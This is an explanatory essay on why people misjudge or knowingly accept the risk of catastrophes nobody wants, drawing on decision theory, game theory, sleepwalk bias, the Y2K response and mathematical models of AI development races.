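# Why people underestimate catastrophes that nobody wants, and how desperation and fear drive races toward disaster

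## Two different mistakes: misjudging a danger and accepting it

An unwanted catastrophe is a disaster that every party able to cause or prevent it would prefer to avoid. Two drivers whose lanes merge ahead can collide, although neither wants a collision and either could prevent one by braking. Two nuclear-armed states can likewise go from a crisis to a war that both governments strongly want to avoid. The definition excludes terrorist attacks and wars of conquest, where at least one party wants the destruction.

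Many unwanted catastrophes arise in races, which are contests where each party gains by being first or strongest but haste raises a danger they all share. A driver who speeds up to get ahead of another gains a place in the queue but makes a crash more likely for both. A state that keeps its missiles ready to launch within minutes gains some protection against a surprise attack, but it also makes a false alarm more likely to start a war. Companies and states competing to build advanced artificial intelligence may be in another such race.

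People often infer that a disaster nobody wants will not happen. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky also starts from the observation that few people would prefer to destroy the world, but he concludes that anyone who did destroy it would probably do so by mistake. "Mistake" here can mean either misjudgement or risk acceptance. Misjudgement is giving a catastrophe a lower probability than the available evidence supports. Risk acceptance is going ahead despite giving the catastrophe a substantial probability, because the alternatives look worse. The two look alike from outside but call for different remedies. A good warning may stop someone who has misjudged the danger, but someone who has accepted it already knows what the warning contains.

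The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the standard view, which some philosophers dispute, that a person's beliefs and her desires or values together determine what she chooses. On this view, misjudging a danger is a fault in her beliefs, while accepting it depends on how much she values the options open to her.

### Probability and expected value

A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief that something is true or will happen, on a scale from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). It applies even when there is no record of similar events to count. *Subjective degree of belief*, an introductory article from Understanding Uncertainty, gives an example from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in which a surgeon told the first heart transplant patient that he had a 70% chance of survival, before any such operation had taken place. The number was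 meaningless as a frequency but made sense as a degree of belief, which the patient could use.

Such beliefs are harder to measure and harder to prove wrong. One way to measure them is to ask what bets a person would take, but people would refuse to bet on some matters, and nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. To check a driver's estimate of the risk of a road accident, an analyst can compare it with accident statistics. For a catastrophe without precedent, the only standard is the probability that the evidence supports, and well-informed people may disagree about what that is.

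Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Yudkowsky gives the example of a financial instrument that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability in each period. Its expected value is $9.80 minus $20, an average loss of $10.20 per period. But a trader who held it for twenty periods would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing a loss, and could easily mistake it for a steady source of profit.

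Decision theorists usually work with utility, a measure of how strongly a person prefers an outcome, because losing nine times as much money can be far more than nine times as bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility as the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the same entry, the theory often predicts people's decisions wrongly, which leaves open whether they ought to follow it. The calculation below is therefore a way to sort cases, not a description of how people think.

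### A project that pays 100 and may cost 900

Suppose a person deciding whether to start a project values success at 100 and catastrophe at −900. The true risk of catastrophe is 10%, so the project's expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 900 = 0.

Whether to go ahead depends on what else the person could do. Ruth knows the true risk is 10% and has an alternative worth 50, so she refuses. Martin has the same alternative but believes the risk is 1%. He computes 0.99 × 100 minus 0.01 × 900, which is 90, and goes ahead. This is misjudgement, because at the true risk he gives up 50 for something worth nothing on average. Ines knows the risk is 10%, but her alternative is worth minus 50, perhaps because her firm will fail without the project. She also goes ahead, which is risk acceptance. Tom has both Martin's belief and Ines's poor alternative.

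| | Believed risk | Alternative | Computed value of project | Choice | Choice after learning the true risk | Choice if the alternative becomes worth 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 10% | 50 | 0 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Martin | 1% | 50 | 90 | goes ahead | refuses | goes ahead |
| Ines | 10% | −50 | 0 | goes ahead | goes ahead | refuses |
| Tom | 1% | −50 | 90 | goes ahead | goes ahead | goes ahead |

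Martin stops if he gets accurate information and Ines stops if she gets a better alternative, but neither remedy works on the other person. Tom refuses only if he gets both, so people running a campaign who gave him accurate figures might wrongly conclude that he had not listened when he carried on. In general, a person goes ahead if they believe the risk is below (100 − *a*)/1,000, where *a* is the value of the alternative. The limit is a 5% risk when the alternative is worth 50 and 15% when it is worth minus 50.

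Yudkowsky describes a real counterpart to Martin, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included two winners of the Nobel Prize in Economics. The fund had borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of equity, and its model, based on historical data, gave a negligible probability to the market movements that came in 1998. It lost more than $500 million in one day that year. A heart transplant patient is closer to Ines. A healthy person would be unlikely to accept a 30% chance of dying in an operation, but for someone with a failing heart the alternative may be worse.

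Ines makes no mistake by her own reckoning, since the project is worth 50 more to her than the alternative. Her choice can still be a bad one in two ways. She may be wrong about the alternative, as when a government believes that a rival is about to attack and the rival has no such plan. Or other people may bear much of the loss. If the loss of 900 is split equally between Ines and nine others, but she alone collects the 100, the project's expected value is still zero for the ten together. For her it is 90 minus 9, or 81, so she would go ahead even with Ruth's comfortable alternative.

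### Why the choice alone does not reveal the cause

An observer who sees only that Martin and Ines went ahead cannot tell them apart. Manski (2004) argues in *Measuring Expectations* that observed choices are often consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that economists have usually dealt with this by assuming that people's expectations are correct. A study of misjudgement cannot make that assumption, because it rules out misjudgement from the start.

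Manski illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have read this as a taste for fairness. Manski imagines proposers with one of two aims, to maximise their own payoff or to give equal weight to the responder's, and one of three beliefs about how the chance of acceptance rises with the offer. Of the six resulting types, four do best by offering exactly half, and two of those four are purely selfish. The selfish types offer half because they expect responders to reject much lower offers. Manski proposes asking people for their subjective probabilities and combining the answers with data on their choices.

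Psychologists who study risk also separate how risky something seems from how willing a person is to accept that risk. Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, asked 359 English- and French-speaking North Americans how likely they were to do 30 risky things, such as taking a weekend sky-diving class or putting a tenth of their yearly income into a new business. They also asked how risky each one seemed. Risk taking varied about seven times as much within one person, across five areas of life, as it did between people. Blais and Weber interpret this and earlier research as showing that most of the variation comes from how risky the activities seem, while a person's willingness to accept a given amount of perceived risk stays fairly constant. In the investment experiments in *Perceived risk attitudes* (1997), choices likewise shifted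 along with perceptions of risk, and most investors kept the same preference for perceived risk across two series of decisions.

This is a limited reason to look at beliefs first when people take surprising risks. A difference in perceived risk does not show whose perception is wrong. Blais and Weber had no time to ask about perceived benefits, which are half of the trade-off. Their respondents reported what they would probably do about ordinary hazards, and the study did not put anyone in a desperate position or in a contest with a rival. Weber notes in *Personality and risk taking* that little is known about what determines a person's attitude to perceived risk.

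### Two games

Ruth, Martin, Ines and Tom each decide alone, but in a race the result also depends on what others do. Two simple games describe most of what matters in a race.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor questions two prisoners separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation are usually credited with discovering it. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and confessing "defecting". In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

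| Prisoner's dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. So A defects whatever B does. B reasons the same way, and both get 2 when they could have had 3. Each player needs to know only his own payoffs. Neither has to misjudge anything, and a more accurate forecast of the bad outcome would not change their choices if the payoffs stayed the same.

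The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, assigns a value of 4 to a share of the stag, 3 to a hare, and 0 to hunting the stag alone.

| Stag hunt | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

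Here A prefers to cooperate if B will. The outcome is stable if both hunt stag or both hunt hare, and which of these happens depends on what each hunter believes the other will do. With these payoffs, A should hunt stag only if B is more than 75% likely to do so. A hunter who has no idea what B will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, should hunt hare. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where each man does worst if he rows alone.

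Trust is harder to sustain among more parties. If a stag hunt needs everyone to succeed, and each partner independently has a 90% chance of cooperating, hunting stag is justified with one partner but not with three, because the chance that all three cooperate is about 73%. Hume observed that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand people could hardly do so.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms supposes that after each round there is a 60% chance of another, and that players either always defect or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Two conditional cooperators expect a total of 7.5 each. A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 7, so cooperating is better against a conditional cooperator. Against a constant defector, defecting is better, with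 an expected total of 5 rather than 4. Each player's best choice now depends on whether they trust the other to cooperate, rather than defection being tempting whatever the other does. This change requires a good enough chance of another round. With the same payoffs and a chance below 50%, defecting is again the better choice. That matters for races that one party might win for good, and for catastrophes large enough to prevent another round.

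### Two questions, and what would answer them

The best evidence that people underestimate the probability of catastrophes they don't want would be forecasts, made beforehand, that were lower than the evidence at the time warranted. The forecasts would have to cover many cases, including ones where no disaster followed. If they matched how often disasters happened, or were too high, that would count against the claim. Experiments could also test whether not wanting an outcome makes people underestimate it. It does if people who see the same evidence give an outcome a lower probability the more they would hate it.

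A single disaster after a low forecast proves little, since an event with a 1% probability should still happen about once in a hundred times. Hindsight also makes such forecasts look worse than they were. Yudkowsky reports an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, based on a real lawsuit, about a city that chose not to hire someone to watch a drawbridge, though a blockage there could cause a flood. Of the people given only what the city knew beforehand, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to require precautions. Of those also told that a flood had occurred, 57% thought it had been so likely that the city was negligent, and the figure was still 56% when people were explicitly told to avoid hindsight. Later verdicts that leaders "should have seen it coming" are therefore weak evidence, and documents from before the event are much better.

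To test the claim that desperation and fear make people accept more danger in a contest, researchers can compare people who state the same probability of disaster but are in different positions: behind or ahead, secure or close to the desperation threshold (the level of resources below which basic needs go unmet), trusting a rival or afraid of one. If those who are behind, in need or afraid proceed more often, that supports the claim, especially if an experimenter assigned the positions at random. If they proceed less often or equally often, that counts against it.

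People's circumstances may also change their beliefs about a danger. Someone with no good alternative has reason to hope that a gamble will work, and that hope may lead them to expect success. A study that records only choices would count this as risk acceptance when it is at least partly misjudgement, so researchers also need to ask people how likely they think each outcome is. Historians can sometimes make the same check using letters and minutes. A leader who privately thought the odds were poor and went ahead anyway was accepting a risk, while one who expected a quick and easy success, against the evidence available at the time, had misjudged it.

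## The argument that a disaster nobody wants will not happen

People who infer that an unwanted catastrophe will not happen seldom spell out their reasoning. The full argument needs five premises:

1. Every party able to cause or prevent the disaster would prefer to avoid it.
2. They will recognise the danger in time.
3. Once they recognise it, each party's own interest favours prevention.
4. They are able to prevent it, acting together where no one can do it alone.
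5. No accident causes the disaster first.

These premises support the conclusion, but they are a lot to assume. Someone who is 95% sure of each one and treats them as independent should be only about 77% sure that all five are true. If any premise is false, the argument no longer rules out the disaster, though luck may still prevent it.

### Where each premise held and where it failed

The first premise, that nobody wants the disaster, was true of the year-2000 bug, because no government or company wanted its computers to fail on 1 January 2000. It is false when someone with the power to bring about an event wants it and others regard it as a disaster. A reader commenting on *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, a 2016 essay by the researcher Stefan Schubert, gives the example of Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union. Hitler wanted the invasion, although many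 German generals had concluded that the country must never again fight on two fronts and an observer could have expected them to talk him out of it.

People recognised the danger to the ozone layer in time. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first signal for action on CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to 1974. The atmospheric scientists Paul Crutzen, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina documented and publicised the damage. According to *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (2022), this work prompted scientific societies and later international organisations to react, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. The financial crisis of 2008 was harder to foresee. In one comment on Schubert's essay, a hypothetical trader reasons that he can be reckless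 because the monetary authorities have solved the problem of recessions. Traders who thought this way made a crisis more likely by trusting somebody else to prevent it.

Whether self-interest favours prevention depends on who pays, who benefits, and when. A bank that repaired its own software before 2000 protected its own accounts, so it had good reason to pay for the work. A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. The European Environment Agency notes that the costs of prevention are usually immediate and easy to assign, while the costs of failing to act are vaguer and come later. It dates the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, but asbestos remained in wide use for most of the next century. In a race, a party may gain by going ahead even when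 it sees the danger clearly.

Governments cooperated on the year-2000 bug. Representatives of more than 120 countries met at the United Nations in December 1998, and two months later the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) began helping national coordinators share ways to find and repair faults. Everyone on the Titanic wanted to survive, and the crew had more than two and a half hours between the collision and the sinking. But the ship carried too few lifeboats, and many of them were partly empty when they left.

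The last premise came close to failing in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning satellite indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to decide whether the signal was real. According to *People will try to make ASI*, an essay about artificial intelligence, the satellite was working properly and procedure required him to report an attack. Petrov wasn't yet sure that the alarm was false, but he reported it as false, partly because he doubted that the United States would attack with only five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the signal. Earlier that month, a Korean Airlines passenger plane had accidentally strayed into Soviet airspace and Soviet forces had shot it down, killing almost 300 people. The premise also has to hold for as long as the danger lasts. If the chance of a fatal accident is 1% a year, the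 chance of at least one over fifty years is about 40%.

### Sleepwalk bias

The argument is more plausible as a claim about probability than as a proof. People try harder to prevent a disaster as the danger becomes clearer, even if they were not far-sighted at the start, so a forecaster who assumes that everyone will carry on as before will overestimate the risk. In *People will try to make ASI*, a fictional character, Bob, makes this argument about AI that surpasses human abilities. He expects small catastrophes to come before large ones, and thinks the small ones will lead people to coordinate because no one wants to die.

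AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) gives Bob some support. It covered 20 possible cases of people acting on a problem a decade or more in advance. Even efforts that at first seemed to offer no feedback turned out to offer some, so people could learn from their mistakes. But the survey found no clear case of people dealing with a severe and complex problem decades ahead without feedback, and each case got only about half an hour of research. The survey provides little evidence about how people would do if the first mistake were fatal.

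Schubert uses the term "sleepwalk bias" for forecasters' tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a foreseen disaster. His examples are Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, predictions of environmental disasters and resource shortages, and the year-2000 bug. He thinks a catastrophe could have happened in most of these cases if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

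He suggests two causes. The first is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Anyone can divide the world's known oil reserves by annual consumption, but predicting when oil will run short also means predicting prices, exploration and substitutes. The second is that people confuse warnings with predictions. An engineer who says that a dam will burst may mean that it will burst unless someone repairs it. If a crew then repairs the dam, listeners who took the warning as a prediction will think the engineer was too pessimistic. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point about Thomas Malthus, who is often said to have wrongly predicted famine. In the commenter's reading, Malthus wrote that food would run out if the population grew without limit, which it has not done.

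### Predictions that defeat themselves

A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Schubert observes that a warning of what will happen "if no action is taken" may have little effect, because everyone knows that somebody will take action. A forecaster who says outright that disaster is likely may frighten people into preventing it, which would make the forecast false.

Suppose that the risk of a flood is 60% if nobody prepares, and that every 10 points in the published forecast prompt enough work on the dykes to lower the risk by 5 points. If forecasters publish 60%, the risk falls to 30%. If they publish 10%, it falls only to 55%. Only a forecast of 40% is still right after people react to it. According to a comment on *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, at least one such forecast must exist if the risk changes smoothly with the published number. There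 may be none if people react abruptly, for example if they do nothing until the forecast passes 50% and then cut the risk to 20%. The essay recommends conditional forecasts, such as 60% without work on the dykes and 30% with it.

The same example shows a danger in believing that unwanted disasters do not happen. People who believe this will accept the 10% forecast, so they will do little work on the dykes and face a 55% risk. Schubert acknowledges that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves just as pessimistic ones can.

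It is hard to show that a confident forecast changed the outcome in a particular case. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) discusses the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American presidential election, where confident forecasts may have made one side complacent and mobilised the other. But many things contributed to both results.

### How past warnings turned out

Some replies to Schubert listed disasters that people failed to prevent, including the First World War, which followed a crisis of more than a month. Schubert answered that he had never denied that people sleepwalk into disasters, only claimed that they do so less often than others expect. A counter-example would have to be a disaster that leaders failed to prevent even though observers had expected them to prevent it.

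Another reader said that answering the question requires a representative sample of predictions and warnings, which would be hard to collect. It is easy to think of disasters that people averted and of others that happened despite warnings. Disasters that never happened are also hard to interpret, because people may have averted them or been lucky, or the danger may never have been real.

No study of this kind appears to exist. The nearest ones examine whether warnings were valid, but not whether a response then averted the harm. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used an earlier researcher's list to examine 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971. According to Resources' review of his book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often true than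 those from officials or campaigners, while the amount of press coverage was unrelated to whether a warning was true.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013) examined 88 cases that critics had called regulatory false alarms and accepted only four, including the American swine flu scare of 1976 and the restrictions on saccharin. About a third of the 88 involved real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. To count as a false alarm, a case had to have led regulators to act, and later evidence had to have shown with high confidence that the risk did not exist. This excluded the mistaken claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, because no regulator had acted on it. Responding to an earlier publication of the study, Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that its criteria label many highly uncertain risks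 as real. Even with better criteria, a collection of alleged false alarms could not show how often warnings in general come true.

### How much of the good outcome in 2000 was due to the response?

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Many people feared that payrolls, bank transfers, power stations and telephone networks would fail at about the same time. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, reports that the United States spent an estimated $100 billion on preparations. Hundreds of faults still occurred, including late Medicare payments and double charges on credit cards, but none caused serious disruption. The committee judged that the spending had been necessary.

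Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern European countries did almost nothing, but neither had significant trouble. Many small businesses also came through without preparing. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Quiggin reasons that since nobody reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. He would have repaired most systems only when they failed.

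The comparison with Italy is weaker because unprepared countries received help from prepared ones. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that suppliers released software patches worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves. The International Y2K Cooperation Center reports that the cost of repairs fell from an estimated $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 to a few cents, because automatic tools improved. Quiggin asks why Australia should not then have waited, as Italy did. This is a good objection to Australia's spending, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to develop the tools and find out which equipment was safe.

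Part of the forecasting error came from overestimating the hazard itself rather than misjudging the response to it. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and power-plant controls, would fail. By the end of 1999, tests suggested the rate was 0.001%. The year-2000 bug is therefore not a clean example of sleepwalk bias. Schubert's explanation fits another part of the record better. The Center, which was following the repairs closely, predicted few serious disruptions or none from September 1999 onward.

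The verdicts of those involved do not settle whether the repairs were needed. Quiggin notes that anyone who advised against repairs risked blame for a failure, while anyone who overspent could credit the spending for the quiet outcome. He found no serious evaluation afterwards, and recalls in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory". In surveys before 2000, over 70% of companies said they had already had year-2000 faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. This suggests that the faults were real and that most were easy to fix. The repairs probably prevented a good deal of trouble in payrolls, accounts and government records, which depend heavily on dates, but a general collapse of power and telephone networks was probably never likely.

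### When people are likely to respond

The year-2000 bug was a favourable case for the argument, however serious the bug really was. Programmers could test for the fault in advance by setting a computer's clock forward, and everyone knew the deadline. Each system had an owner who would suffer if it failed and could usually afford to repair it.

People are likely to recognise a problem before it is too late if the danger is visible and they have enough time. If an identifiable actor would bear the loss, that actor has an interest in preventing it, as long as prevention costs less than the loss it is expected to avert. Such actors can also work together if they depend on one another, as countries did on the year 2000 computer problem, because a failure at a foreign bank or supplier could hurt them too. Even slow agreement can come in time if the damage is gradual. The Montreal Protocol came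 thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs, and damage to the ozone layer built up slowly enough to allow for that delay.

Schubert's list of situations in which people may sleepwalk into disaster is nearly the reverse. The disaster may come too fast or be hard to observe, or voters may care more about immediate concerns. The parties may be in conflict, each may leave the work to others, or the problem may prove technically harder than they expected. He suspects that forecasters do not distinguish enough between easy and hard cases, so they expect too much sleepwalking where a response is likely and sometimes too little where it is not.

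A party that sees a danger clearly and has every reason to prevent it can still cause a disaster by accident if it acts on a faulty signal. Time to notice and correct the error helps. A company that found a wrong date on its invoices in January 2000 could reprint them the next day. In 1983 neither the American nor the Soviet government wanted a nuclear war, but the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had only minutes to judge whether a warning of American missiles was false.

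## Races that end badly although nobody misjudges the risk

People who see a danger clearly can still bring about a disaster that none of them wants, as in the prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) credits the psychologist Robyn Dawes with the same point about dilemmas that involve many people.

The main alternative to psychological explanations of reckless races is that people may race even when they judge the risk correctly. If people with accurate beliefs would have raced anyway, evidence that the actual racers were biased does not show that the bias caused the disaster. Several researchers have modeled such races mathematically, mostly with advanced AI in mind. In all of these models, well-informed parties can race into disaster, but the models differ on whether a worse catastrophe would make the parties more careful.

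### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

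A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is 1, the largest possible lead in capability equals what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

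Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The same cut lowers the team's expected payoff by ε/*n*, because it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning and the risk of disaster if it won is now ε higher. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, teams choose complete safety. With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50%. Both teams know the risk, but this is a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither can do better by changing only its own choice.

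Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
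| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk. Adding teams usually raises it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

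The risk is lowest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take chances, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising, since people usually expect better information to lead to better decisions.

The value of *e* depends partly on how bad the disaster is, because *e* is the loss from being beaten divided by the loss from a disaster, both measured from a team's own success. If a disaster is ten times as bad as being beaten, *e* is 0.1, and two teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, take full precautions at *µ* = 1. A worse disaster therefore makes these teams more careful. The highest risks in the table are for teams that consider losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

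### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a different conclusion. Two states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. The AI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy, and it is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the follower gets a share *S* of its value. If it is not, both states suffer damage *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

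- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is higher. Both payoffs include (1 − π)*D*, so it cancels, and a state deploys whenever (1 − 2*S*)π*V* exceeds *I*.

For example, suppose the winner takes everything, so *S* is 0, and π is 90%, *V* is 100, *I* is 10 and *D* is 900. The leader expects 90 − 90 − 10 = −10 and the follower expects −90. Deploying has a negative expected value, but it is still 80 better than following. If the damage rises to 9,000, the leader expects −820 and the follower −900, so the difference is still 80.

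Tan's "suicide region" is the range of values of *V* at which a state deploys even though it expects a loss from doing so. The region runs from about 11 to 111 when the damage is 900, and from about 11 to 1,011 when the damage is 9,000. More severe catastrophes enlarge the region without deterring anyone. Tan concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, and recommends changing the payoffs instead. A regulator could require only the leader to post a bond, which it would forfeit if it deployed without a safety certificate, or a treaty could give the follower part of the prize. If the two states shared the prize equally, neither would gain by being first.

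### What one party's restraint changes

The damage cancels out only because the follower faces the same risk as the leader. Tan openly assumes that a state can't change the likelihood of catastrophe by waiting, because its rival will deploy instead. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that holds back may avoid the war, so it has more reason to hold back the more destructive the war would be.

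In general, a party races if its private gain from racing exceeds the reduction in total risk that its own restraint would bring, multiplied by the damage. Suppose that the private gain is 50, including whatever the party would lose by letting a rival win. If its restraint changes nothing, it races however large the damage is. If its restraint would cut the risk from 10% to 8%, the comparison is as follows:

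| Damage | Expected damage that restraint avoids | Private gain from racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 18 | 50 | races |
| 9,000 | 180 | 50 | holds back |

The party changes its mind when the damage reaches 2,500. The total risk does not enter the comparison, because part of that risk remains whatever the party does. With damage of 900, it expects to lose 72 to a catastrophe even if it holds back.

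In Tan's own account of safety, the probability that the AI is safe rises with the time spent on research, so a cut of two percentage points in the risk is easy to obtain. If ten years of research have brought the risk down to 10%, one more year lowers it to about 8%. So if one state's waiting delays the first deployment by a year, the damage no longer cancels. Tan accepts something close to this when the leader can verify that its rival is far behind, and expects such a leader to put safety first. The cancellation describes the situation well when both states could deploy tomorrow, but poorly when the race has years to run.

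Restraint by one party may achieve little when there are many. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares three competing AI laboratories with the same three under a common speed limit. In the race, AI takes 18 months to advance from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under the limit, the same advance takes 69 months and the probability is about 4%. If only one laboratory slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed.

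A state that believes its own AI would be safer than its rival's may see restraint as dangerous, because letting the rival win would raise the risk. If the difference in risk is two percentage points and the damage would be 9,000, racing is worth an extra 180 to the state, and this amount grows with the damage. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". Both states may reason this way, but at least one of them must be wrong about being safer, so misjudgement can contribute to a race that could happen without it.

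### When a pause serves self-interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when a state would choose a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans in virtually every economically relevant field. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. The risk of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose *C*.

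When the states are equally capable, each has a 50% chance of winning if they make the same choice. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time, if technological uncertainty (σ in the model) is low, at 0.1. With *W* = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, the options compare as follows:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning safely by pausing | 50% | 18% |
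| Chance of winning safely by racing | 69% | 43% |
| Total risk of catastrophe if the state pauses | 0% | 12.3% |
| Total risk of catastrophe if the state races | 12.3% | 15% |
| Pausing is better if *C* exceeds | 1.6 | 8.9 |

Under the rule about restraint, each threshold is the added chance of a safe win divided by the added risk. If the rival pauses, racing adds 19 points to the chance of a safe win and 12.3 points to the risk, which gives a threshold of about 1.6. If the rival also races, racing adds 24 points to the chance of a safe win but only 2.7 points to the risk, because the rival would probably have won and caused the danger anyway. A state that values winning at 100 and catastrophe at −900, as Ruth did, has a *C* of 9. That is above both thresholds, so the state would pause even if its rival raced.

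Below 1.6 both states race. Above 8.9 both pause. In between they are in a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on trust.

The general formulas also depend on the capability gap. Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, *s* the safety level of a racing state (0.85 here), and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. A state pauses alongside a pausing rival if *C* is at least

*W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1,

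and pauses against a racing rival if *C* is at least

*sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *q* − 1.

A clear lead makes the laggard harder to persuade to pause but reduces the need for trust. Suppose one state leads by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that a state gains by racing while the other pauses. The leader pauses whenever its rival does, and pauses even against a racing rival if *C* exceeds about 1.4. The laggard joins a pause only if *C* exceeds 3.6, and would pause against a racing leader only if it exceeds 16.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Above 3.6, a joint pause is the only stable outcome, whereas two equal states would need to trust each other until *C* reached 8.9.

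Pausing also becomes easier if winning matters less or if the states are less sure who would win. For equal states, reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

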